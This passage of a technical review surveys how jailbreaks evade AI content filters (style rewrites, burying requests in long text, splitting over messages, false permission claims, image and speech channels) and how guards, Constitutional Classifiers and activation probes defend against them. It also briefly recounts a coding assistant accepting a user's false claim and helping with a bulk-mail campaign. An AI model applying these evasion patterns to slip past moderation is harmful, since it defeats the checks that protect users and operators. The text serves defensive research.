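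Tone can also affect whether a harmful prompt succeeds. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful prompts in 11 styles, such as polite, fearful and threatening, and sent them to 16 models without a separate filter. Fearful, curious and compassionate wording generally worked best, while hostile wording was among the least effective. For prompts from HarmBench, the average success rate rose from about 10% in the original wording to 36% with natural-sounding rewrites. No single style averaged more than 13.8%, so the 36% figure seems to count a prompt as successful if any style worked. An attacker would therefore gain mainly from trying several styles.

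As a remedy, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each prompt in a neutral style before the model read it, which brought the average on HarmBench back to 11%. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks, the neutral versions succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 32% for the original prompts, so the rewriting probably removed some of the jailbreak framing as well. This method requires an extra call to a large model for every prompt, and on a fiction service it could remove the voice the user asked for. Panda and Rai didn't measure its effect on harmless prompts or test it against attackers who know about the rewriting.

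### A short harmful passage in a long story

Filters can miss even an explicit request when it is buried in a long text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on short harmful texts inserted into harmless Wikipedia passages. As the total length rose from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful texts that the guards caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points.

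| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 83.0% | 77.5% | 70.1% | 32.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

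The two middle lengths are the most relevant to role-play, since a character description and a long chat can easily reach several thousand words. WildGuard, one of the better guards on short prompts, caught only about one in seven harmful texts at 4,096 words. At the longest length, some of its misses were format errors, because 40% of its outputs had no readable verdict.

To separate the effect of length from that of harmless filler, the team also repeated each harmful text until it filled the whole input. Detection fell by 18 points, compared with 51 with the filler, so most of the loss came from the harmful part being a small share of the text. In six guards examined more closely, the share of attention on the harmful part fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found a similar effect in general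 language models, which became worse at picking out a fixed number of harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones increased.

These experiments may understate the problem for fiction, because a jailbreak story can be written to make the harmful text seem natural. The Wikipedia passages were not written for that purpose, though some were on related topics.

One remedy is to split a long text into pieces and check each one. With settings chosen by text length, this improved the six guards' average results across five test sets by 22% without retraining. Making selected attention heads focus more sharply improved the average by 13%.

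Splitting a story into pieces means running the filter on each one, so false alarms can add up across the pieces as they do across the messages of a long conversation. Splitting could also separate the clues to an indirect request, so that the filter never checks them together.

### Requests spread over several messages

A filter that reads only the latest message can't take earlier messages into account. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, divides harmful tasks into steps that look harmless individually. None of the guard models flagged more than 5% of the first steps. When the testers joined all the steps, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27% of the tasks, up from 4%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%.

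Reading the whole sequence therefore helped a lot, but Llama Guard 3 still missed nearly three quarters of the tasks. A more capable model may do better with the same information. In Giarrusso and colleagues' test, GPT-5 read all the user's messages and caught most of the attacks. The two tests used very different attacks, though, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

The main drawbacks of reading the whole conversation are that it takes more computing and that harm can get lost in the longer text, which is the dilution that Chen and colleagues measured. In a conversation with 30 user messages of equal length, a filter that rereads all of them each time processes 465 messages' worth of text instead of 30, unless it can reuse its earlier work. A sensible compromise might be to check the latest message alone and then again with the recent conversation, although this would give the filter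 two chances to raise a false alarm.

### A filter that understands less than the model

The main model may understand an indirect request that a smaller filter can't. This resembles mismatched generalization, except that the gap is between two models.

A larger filter isn't necessarily better at recognizing harmful requests. The three Qwen3Guard models in *AgentHazard* had 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and performed almost equally well, which suggests that their shared training data limited them more than their size did.

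Reasoning guards have had mixed results on indirect requests, though reasoning should help them follow hints. In Karne's test, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught the most indirect requests but missed about a quarter of the blunt ones, while the other three guards missed 1% to 6% of the blunt ones. In the long-text test, the 20-billion-parameter version held up best, but a reasoning guard from Nvidia fell from 77.2% to 14.6%. Because gpt-oss-safeguard also differs from the other guards in size and training, reasoning alone can't explain why it did well. In Ferrao and colleagues' comparison, the reasoning version scored 4.4 F1 points higher than the simplest version but took over five times as long per prompt.

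Fast prompt filters also have a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that if time-lock puzzles (problems that take a set amount of computing to solve) exist, then some language models will answer harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived. The proof rules out a universal guarantee for fast prompt filters, but it doesn't predict how often a real filter will fail.

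### Claims that the filter can't check

Many real attackers don't need anything this elaborate. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) analysed prompt logs that attackers had left on machines running AI coding assistants, and found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied.

Attackers often said that they owned the target equipment, or described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty (a programme that pays people for reporting flaws). Some split risky work across several sessions and files, so even a filter that checks a whole conversation would cover only part of the work. Others stored blanket permissions or personas in files that the assistant would read later, and one group replaced overtly malicious verbs with neutral ones. Cisco Talos reports neither a success rate for these methods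 nor separate results for input filters. The logs come from coding work and from attackers who carelessly left them behind, so they may not represent attacks on a fiction or companion service.

A user who falsely claims permission may state the task plainly and lie only about the circumstances, so the request isn't necessarily indirect. In one case, an assistant objected to a bulk-mail campaign because the recipients hadn't signed up. The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the company's own service. The assistant accepted this and even offered an innocent explanation for the data sets' names, which pointed to other companies. A more careful reader could have noticed that contradiction. When a false claim contradicts nothing in the text, a filter would need evidence from outside the conversation to detect it, such as proof of whether the user controls the system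 in question.

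## When the request arrives by image or sound

Llama Guard let through every image role-play attack in Ma and colleagues' test because the typed text was harmless and the request was in a picture. A better text filter would also have let these attacks through.

### Harmless parts that add up to a request

Suppose Ana photographs a note that says "On what date is my surprise party?" and types "Please answer this." Her whole request is in the picture, and any filter that could read her handwriting would find it in plain words.

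She could instead photograph the blank June page of the kitchen calendar and type, "Where should the balloon sticker go?" The photograph shows only a calendar, and the question might be about a gift bag. Neither is a request for the date of a party on its own, but an assistant that knows the date and processes both could reveal it by naming a square. A text filter that marks the question as safe is correct about the text but still lets the whole message through.

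Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, classify such messages by counting the parts that are harmful on their own. If a message has $n$ parts and $k$ of them are harmful, the harm is

- composed if $k = 0$, as with the calendar and the sticker;
- diluted if $0 < k < n$, as with the note, since the typed part is harmless;
- full if $k = n$.

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example of composed harm. The words "I want to fly" and a picture of a person on a rooftop are each harmless, but together they suggest a risk of suicide.

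A service can filter such messages by converting everything to text, running a separate filter on each channel (text, image, sound or video), or running one guard over the whole message.

### Converting images and speech to text

The first design lets a service keep its text filter:

1. One program extracts any writing from the picture, another writes a caption for the rest, and a speech recognizer transcribes recordings.
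2. The service adds the results to the typed text.
3. The text filter classifies all of it.

This should work for Ana's note. The calendar is harder, because a captioning program that hasn't processed the question about the sticker may describe the photograph only as a kitchen wall. Even with a good caption, the filter has to determine how the sticker relates to the calendar. The request is therefore indirect, and the guards in Karne's test missed many indirect requests.

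Sound loses more when it is converted to text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardReasoner-Omni* that a hostile or urgent tone can make a recording harmful, and a transcript omits that tone. How much this matters depends on what the main model receives. In the voice mode of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one model transcribed the user's speech and the language model received only the transcript, according to Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*. A filter on that transcript had the same information as the language model. GPT-4o processes the sound directly, so a filter that receives only a transcript has less information than the model it protects.

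### Running one filter per channel

In the second design, the typed text goes to a text filter, the picture to an image filter and the recording to an audio filter. If $s_i$ is the score for part $i$, the service blocks the message when

$$\max_i s_i \geq \tau$$

Each filter gets its part of the request in the original form, so an audio filter can use tone of voice. Developers can also replace one filter without changing the others.

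However, no filter receives both the calendar and the sticker, so even perfectly accurate filters would all give low scores and the message would pass. Composed harm makes up 1,450 of the 11,024 attacks in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, which means that separate filters that never made a mistake would catch at most 86.8% of the attacks.

Separate filters also can't use one part of a message to establish that another is harmless. If someone types "How do I kill this?" under a photograph of a dandelion, the photograph shows that the question is about a weed, but the text filter receives only the words. False alarms also add up, so four filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless parts would block up to 4% of harmless messages.

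Video poses a similar problem. To test image guards on video, *GuardReasoner-Omni* took 16 frames from each clip and counted the clip as harmful if the guard flagged any frame. This method ignores the order of events, so it can miss harm that depends on that order, as in a step-by-step demonstration whose individual frames all look ordinary.

### Running one guard over the whole message

In the third design, the guard is a multimodal model, so it processes all the parts together and gives a single verdict. It has the information needed to connect the sticker with the calendar, but it still has to learn to do so.

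Jiang and colleagues trained their own guard, PerceptGuard, to make such connections. Let $r_J$ be its risk score for the whole message, $r_i$ its score for part $i$ alone, and $r_h$ its score for the harmful part when there is exactly one. During training, the guard incurs a penalty whenever it breaks the rule that applies:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{composed harm:} \quad & r_J \geq \max_i r_i + 0.2 \\
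\text{diluted harm:} \quad & r_J \geq r_h - 0.05 \\
\text{harmless message:} \quad & r_J \leq \max_i r_i + 0.05
\end{aligned}
$$

If the calendar scores 0.03 and the sticker question 0.05, the whole message must score at least 0.25. The third rule keeps the guard from treating every combination of text and picture as suspicious. A score of 0.25 is below the guard's threshold of 0.5, so the rules alone don't ensure that the guard flags the message. The training therefore also includes ordinary safe and unsafe labels for whole messages.

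The guard caught 71.4% of the benchmark's attacks with those labels but none of the rules. Adding the rules raised this to 76.2%. Training on written explanations and attack-type labels brought it to 86.1%.

A joint guard can be slow if it writes out its reasoning. GuardReasoner-Omni averaged about 280 tokens per verdict until its developers rewarded shorter answers, which cut the average to 177 without reducing accuracy. PerceptGuard learns from written explanations but gives its verdict without generating an explanation.

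### Four joint guards and their training data

Llama Guard 4 is the oldest of the four. Meta made it by cutting Llama 4 Scout, a model that accepts images, down to 12 billion parameters and training the result to classify content. It accepts text and images but not sound.

OmniGuard, from December 2025, handles text, images, video and sound and comes in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on more than 210,000 examples, with explanations written by larger models. Only 2,240 of these, about 1%, combine text with an image. The model could therefore learn a lot about harmful text and harmful images, but had few examples of how one changes the meaning of the other.

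The guard's training in one channel carried over to others. In one experiment, the developers left a channel out of training and then tested the guard on that channel. The largest loss was 3.4 points of F1, for text. A version trained without sound scored 65.1% on sound, about the same as versions trained with it (64.6%). These results are encouraging for harm contained in a single channel, but they provide little evidence about composed harm.

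ProGuard, also from December 2025, covers only text and images. Yu and colleagues trained it on a balanced set of 29,070 texts, 27,954 images and 30,000 text-image pairs. GuardReasoner-Omni, first released in February 2026, covers all four channels. Its developers trained it on 181,000 examples, including some that pair two channels, such as text with video, but they acknowledge that few combine three or more.

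### Scores on text and on mixed messages

Yu and colleagues tested several guards and two general models on seven sets of text prompts and one set of prompts with images. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model | Text only | Text with image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard (7B) | 90.0% | 88.4% | −1.6 points |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 89.8% | 80.5% | −9.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 76.0% | −13.8 points |
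| GPT-4o mini | 91.0% | 75.3% | −15.7 points |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 85.4% | 44.5% | −40.9 points |

The guards' text scores are within six points of one another, but their losses when a picture is involved differ widely. Llama Guard 4 loses almost half its score, and Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to training data that is mostly text. ProGuard's loss is small partly because its training pairs and the test pairs come from the same collection, BeaverTails-V. Its 3-billion-parameter version had the same advantage and still lost 9.1 points.

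*GuardReasoner-Omni* reports a similar weakness in Llama Guard 4. These F1 scores are averages over 24 test sets, and the image column includes text-image pairs.

| Model | Text | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 62.8% | 38.8% | 52.7% | – |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 76.9% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 83.6% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (7B) | 82.0% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 86.0% |

Qwen3-Omni, a general model from Alibaba, accepts text, sound, images and video. It did well at moderating text and sound but badly at moderating images and video, so being able to process a channel doesn't by itself make a model good at moderating it.

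GuardReasoner-Omni's results for individual test sets imply an F1 of about 97% on text with images, 15 points above its score on text alone. Most of the text-image pairs come from SPA-VL, which also supplied training data, so the gap doesn't show that mixed messages are easier. In the sample of SPA-VL that Jiang and colleagues used to train their own guard, 3,993 of 3,996 requests were harmful. If the test requests are similar, a guard that flagged every one would score nearly 100%. The other set of pairs, HoliSafe, was not part of the training. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 92.6% on it and Llama Guard 4 scored 36.5%, which is better evidence of a real advantage.

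OmniGuard's 7-billion-parameter version had average F1 scores of 77.2% on text, 74.9% on images, 81.4% on video and 65.8% on sound, over 12 of its 15 test sets. For the other three, which contain mixed messages, *OMNIGUARD* reports accuracy instead, so those results can't be compared with these averages. The guard scored 78.6% on WildGuardMix, a well-known set of text prompts, and 87.8% on a spoken version, but this difference doesn't show that speech is easier to moderate. The two tests can't have used the same labels, because the F1 and accuracy figures together imply that at most 22% of the text items were harmful, compared with at least 39% of the spoken ones.

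F1 scores from different papers are even less comparable. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 4 scores 91.2% in Yu and colleagues' results and 43.7% in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. The guard and test set have the same names in both papers, so the researchers must have run the guard or calculated the score differently.

### Guards that read only text and guards that read more

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark offers a broader comparison. Its attacks target systems that generate video with sound and cover all 11 combinations of two or more of the four channels. Each guard received only the channels it supports, without captions or transcripts. The table shows the share of attacks each guard caught. The last column combines the results for the seven combinations that include text.

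| Guard | Channels it reads | All 11,024 attacks | The 6,699 with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | text | 32.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | text | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | text, images | 33.9% | 52.5% |
| Shieldstral (3B) | text, images | 40.1% | 48.3% |
| SingGuard (4B) | text, images | 59.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | all four | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (3B) | all four | 71.5% | 67.7% |
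| PerceptGuard (3B) | all four | 86.1% | 85.9% |

GuardReasoner-Omni beats Qwen3Guard by 36 points across all the attacks. Most of that lead comes from 4,325 attacks with no text, which Qwen3Guard had to skip. On attacks that include text, the lead is only nine points. A service whose users always type something would therefore gain much less from a joint guard than the overall 36 points.

A guard that reads more channels doesn't necessarily catch more attacks. Nemotron and Shieldstral can use images, but both caught fewer of the attacks that included text than Qwen3Guard did. SingGuard, which can't process sound or video, caught more of these attacks than GuardReasoner-Omni, largely because it caught 96.3% of those that combined text with an image. These guards also differ in training and strictness, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of an extra channel.

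PerceptGuard's lead should be discounted somewhat because its developers also built the benchmark. They kept the test attacks out of its training data, but some of its training attacks came from the same methods as the test attacks.

In 725 of the attacks, the harmful event is split into ordered fragments that are each harmless alone, so these are all cases of composed harm. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 52.1% of them and PerceptGuard caught 91.7%. Of the 400 that included text, the text-only guards Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard flagged 41% and 59%, even though human reviewers had confirmed that the text was harmless on its own. The reviewers may have discounted hints in some fragments, but some of these flags may also be ones that would count as false alarms if the same words appeared in an innocent message.

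The benchmark has a category for jailbreaks but doesn't measure persona frames separately. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 51.0% of the jailbreaks, compared with 85.9% of undisguised attacks. The drop shows that disguise works on joint guards, but it doesn't show how they would handle a character in a story, because many of the jailbreaks use methods developed against image generators.

### Harmless parts can hide a harmful one

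A joint guard can miss a harmful part when harmless ones surround it. Jiang and colleagues took 100 attacks with one harmful part and one harmless part, then added a second and a third harmless part without changing the rest. Qwen3-Omni caught 79 of the original attacks, 70 with the second harmless part and 60 with the third. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 73, 59 and 56. PerceptGuard, which has a rule against dilution, caught 76, 89 and 79.

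This resembles what Chen and colleagues found when they buried a harmful passage in a long text. Separate filters have an advantage here, because a harmless photograph can't affect the verdict of a filter that never receives it. Qwen3Guard flagged 31 of the original attacks and 30 at each later stage. An operator could therefore run a text filter alongside a joint guard and block whatever either one flags, though this would cause more false alarms.

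### Speech

In a 2024 test by Shen and colleagues, text jailbreaks read aloud to GPT-4o's voice mode succeeded 3.3% of the time on average. Fictional storytelling raised the rate to 77.8%. In *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that plain requests read aloud never worked, but persuasive rewrites worked 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the topic and method.

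More recent scores come from guards that process recordings. GuardReasoner-Omni's 7-billion-parameter version achieved an F1 of 100% on spoken versions of the AdvBench requests and 99.95% on a set of audio jailbreaks. On MuTox, a multilingual collection of toxic and harmless speech, it scored only 45.4%. OmniGuard scored 43.7% on the English part of MuTox, and GPT-4o 38.7%.

The near-perfect results on AdvBench are less impressive than they look, because it contains only harmful requests and a guard could score 100% by flagging everything. MuTox also includes harmless speech, and the low scores on it suggest that guards are still poor at telling harmful speech from harmless speech. A voice service for role-play would have the same difficulty, because an actor's angry line and a real threat may sound alike.

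### False alarms on harmless combinations

To measure false alarms, Jiang and colleagues made 550 harmless messages by removing the harmful parts from some of their attacks. They also used 428 text-image pairs from another collection, MMSafeAware, in which the text or image may look unsafe but the pair is harmless. The table shows the share that each guard wrongly flagged, with a dash where they didn't run the test.

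| Guard | 550 harmless messages | 428 misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptGuard | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 10.2% | 65.0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (3B) | 24.0% | 66.6% |
| Shieldstral | – | 56.1% |
| SingGuard | – | 68.2% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | – | 78.3% |

GuardReasoner-Omni wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless messages, and 44% of those that combined an image with sound. It may therefore catch more attacks than Qwen3-Omni partly because it is stricter. The harmless messages come from the settings of harmful scenes, so the rate for holiday photographs is probably lower.

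The misleading pairs matter more for fiction, because they include fictional scenes and references to public-domain works. A joint guard has the information it needs to recognize the dandelion question as harmless, but five of the six guards flagged more than half of the misleading pairs. Those five seem to react to the alarming part of a pair much as a separate filter would.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) imperceptibly altered harmless images, and four multimodal guards blocked requests containing them in 78% to 84% of attempts.

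## Checking the answer and the model's internal activations

When an input filter allows a harmless-looking prompt, the service can still stop the answer. For example, a filter that reads only typed text would let through the message with Ana's photographed note. But if the assistant replies, "Your surprise party is on Thursday, June 18," an output filter could stop the reply without processing the photograph, because the date is in plain words. An output filter could also stop an explicit answer to a request placed inside a character description or spread over several messages.

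### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter that Anthropic trained from a written list of rules, called a constitution. The list covers both permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the rules on permitted content, the filters would block more harmless questions.

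The team produced most of the training data with language models:

1. A model without safety training wrote requests in every category of the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. The team varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Another model generated new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
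4. The team added harmless requests and answers to reduce false alarms.

If a new kind of harm appears, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new data, without waiting to collect real attacks.

The input filter classifies the whole prompt. The output filter runs while the user is already reading the answer, so after every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold, but it can't retract text the user has already received. In one test, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a successful attack on the filters.

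The team tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question on a forbidden subject. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, and none covered all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, so it was too strict for real use.

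The team then used a random sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each layer contributed.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The rates are low even without filters, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the safeguards. The input filter stopped most of the attacks that safety training missed, and the output filter stopped about three quarters of the rest.

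The team made a more practical version by expanding the list of permitted content, adjusting the thresholds and basing the filters on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested it on generated chemical-weapons jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the filters' training. The filters reduced the success rate of these attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. The unfiltered rate was high partly because the team had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training.

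The filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This meant about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same system, reports on a week-long public test in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got answers to all eight questions, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic lists role-play scenarios among the most successful strategies, so role-play can still work when filters check both the prompt and the answer. The post doesn't give a separate success rate for role-play. The test favoured the attackers because they got immediate feedback from an automatic grader and Anthropic didn't change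 the filters during the test.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

In later testing, separate input and output filters missed attacks that split their meaning between the prompt and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the model's answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time in the context of the whole conversation.

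Suppose Ana asks where the balloon sticker should go on her June calendar, and the assistant replies, "On the 18th." An output filter receives only the number. An exchange classifier whose policy protects the party date also receives her question, so it has some evidence that the number reveals that date. It could make this connection without the photograph but would still have to infer what the sticker is for.

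To compare the two designs, the team set both to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the WildChat collection and offered rewards for breaking them. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Participants found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the separate filters and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

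These numbers are so small that, if the two designs were equally strong, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues don't think this had much effect. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is stronger. Four attacks on the separate filters got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

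The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate filters because a larger model checked the answers as well as the prompts.

### Using a cheap check first

A cascade reduces this computation by running a small, fast classifier on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on exchanges that the first one flags. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable, because each one takes some computing time but leads to a refusal only if the second classifier also flags the exchange.

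In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second classifier uses three units of compute per exchange, running it on 100 exchanges takes 300 units. Running the first on all 100 and the second on ten takes 130. The cascade, newer models and software improvements together cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

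The main risk is that the second classifier never checks an attack that the first one misses. The team therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier testing. The cascade had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier alone. However, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

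### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes even less compute, because it uses internal states, or activations, that the main model has to calculate anyway.

At token $t$, let $\psi_t$ be the list of activations from all the model's layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

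Here $W$ contains the weights, $b$ is a constant and $p_t$ is the estimated probability of harm. This probability is above 50% exactly when the score $z_t$ is positive.

Single tokens can cause false alarms, so in training the team averaged the scores over the latest $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose the word "arsenic" in a murder mystery scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. The word alone would give a probability of over 99.9%, but the average score of −1.375 gives 20%. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 would give 88%, so a sustained harmful passage still gets a high probability. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

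Long stories create another problem, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two stories might share a harmless first page, but only one of them goes on to harmful instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared page. The team avoided this by giving the error at each token the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

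where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The probe can then score the first page as harmless with little penalty, even if the story later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless story has a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate filter would need about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did almost as well as a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions.

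Only someone with access to the model's internal activations can use a probe. A service that uses another company's closed model would have to rely on that company's probes or on text filters.

### Why the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes

A second classifier adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first. Anthropic's two text classifiers are both language models that process the same text and were trained on similar data, so a disguised attack that gets past one may also get past the other.

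The probe was trained on the same kind of data, but it uses the main model's internal representation of the exchange. If the model has decoded a disguised request well enough to answer it, its activations may contain signs of the hidden meaning that a separate text classifier would miss. The text classifier can also detect harm that has little effect on the part of the activations the probe measures.

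Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts from most to least suspicious. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The team chose the best weights for these combinations using the test attacks, which makes the result look better, but equal weights worked almost as well. These results show that the probe and the Haiku classifier make more independent mistakes than the two text classifiers do, but the reason is still partly a guess.

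### The combined system

In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier. The system then combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{text}}$$

If the probe's score is 3 and the text classifier's is −1, the combined score is 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 77%. The probe can therefore outweigh a text classifier whose score is on the "harmless" side.

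The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the separate filters.

| System | Serious failures | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

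The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. According to Anthropic, it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak.

The three newer systems failed too rarely for the table to show which is safest. Together they had eight failures in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate filters. If all the systems were equally strong, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 20. The team also changed some questions and rewards between tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

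In a month-long test on real conversations, the final system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% in the first paper. Compared with the newer version of the separate filters in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it, so its main advantage over them is that it is cheaper to run.

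### Applying these methods to role-play

All of these tests concerned text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few stories need technical detail on that subject, so a filter can be strict about it and still interrupt very little fiction. Violence, threats and crime are much more common in ordinary stories, so a service that rewrote the constitution to cover them would probably flag more than 0.05% of its traffic.

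Participants tried role-play among many other techniques, and some also put text in images. Neither paper separately reports how well the filters handled role-play or images. In principle, an output filter for text can check the answer whether the request was typed, photographed or spoken. If the model answers with a picture or speech, the service needs a filter for that medium.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about stories. The Google team tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings contributed to the probes Google now uses in Gemini. These probes check only the input. For one test, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn harmful requests into narratives, then used another automatic check to confirm that the answers were still harmful.

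| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Narrative attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Ordinary coding prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 47.6% | 99.1% | 1.1% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 42.5% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Same probe, different scoring rule | 8.1% | 23.0% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 8.6% | 20.7% | 6.1% | 0.3% |

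The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request in a long prompt barely raises the result. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of dilution in text guards. The chosen probe avoids it by averaging scores over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average.

Narratives still raised the chosen probe's miss rate from about 9% to 42%, while the text classifier's rose only to 21%. The text classifier therefore handled this disguise better than the probe, although Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output.

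The narratives probably made many of the requests indirect, and indirect wording seems to weaken a model's internal sign of harm more than a persona does. A probe may therefore be better at detecting a plainly worded harmful request in a butler's story than one woven into the plot. No study described here tests the same probe on both.

A cascade can recover some of the misses. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe decides cases with very low or very high scores and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. A narrative with a very low probe score would still get through. The team also acknowledges that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

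### Moderation by several agents

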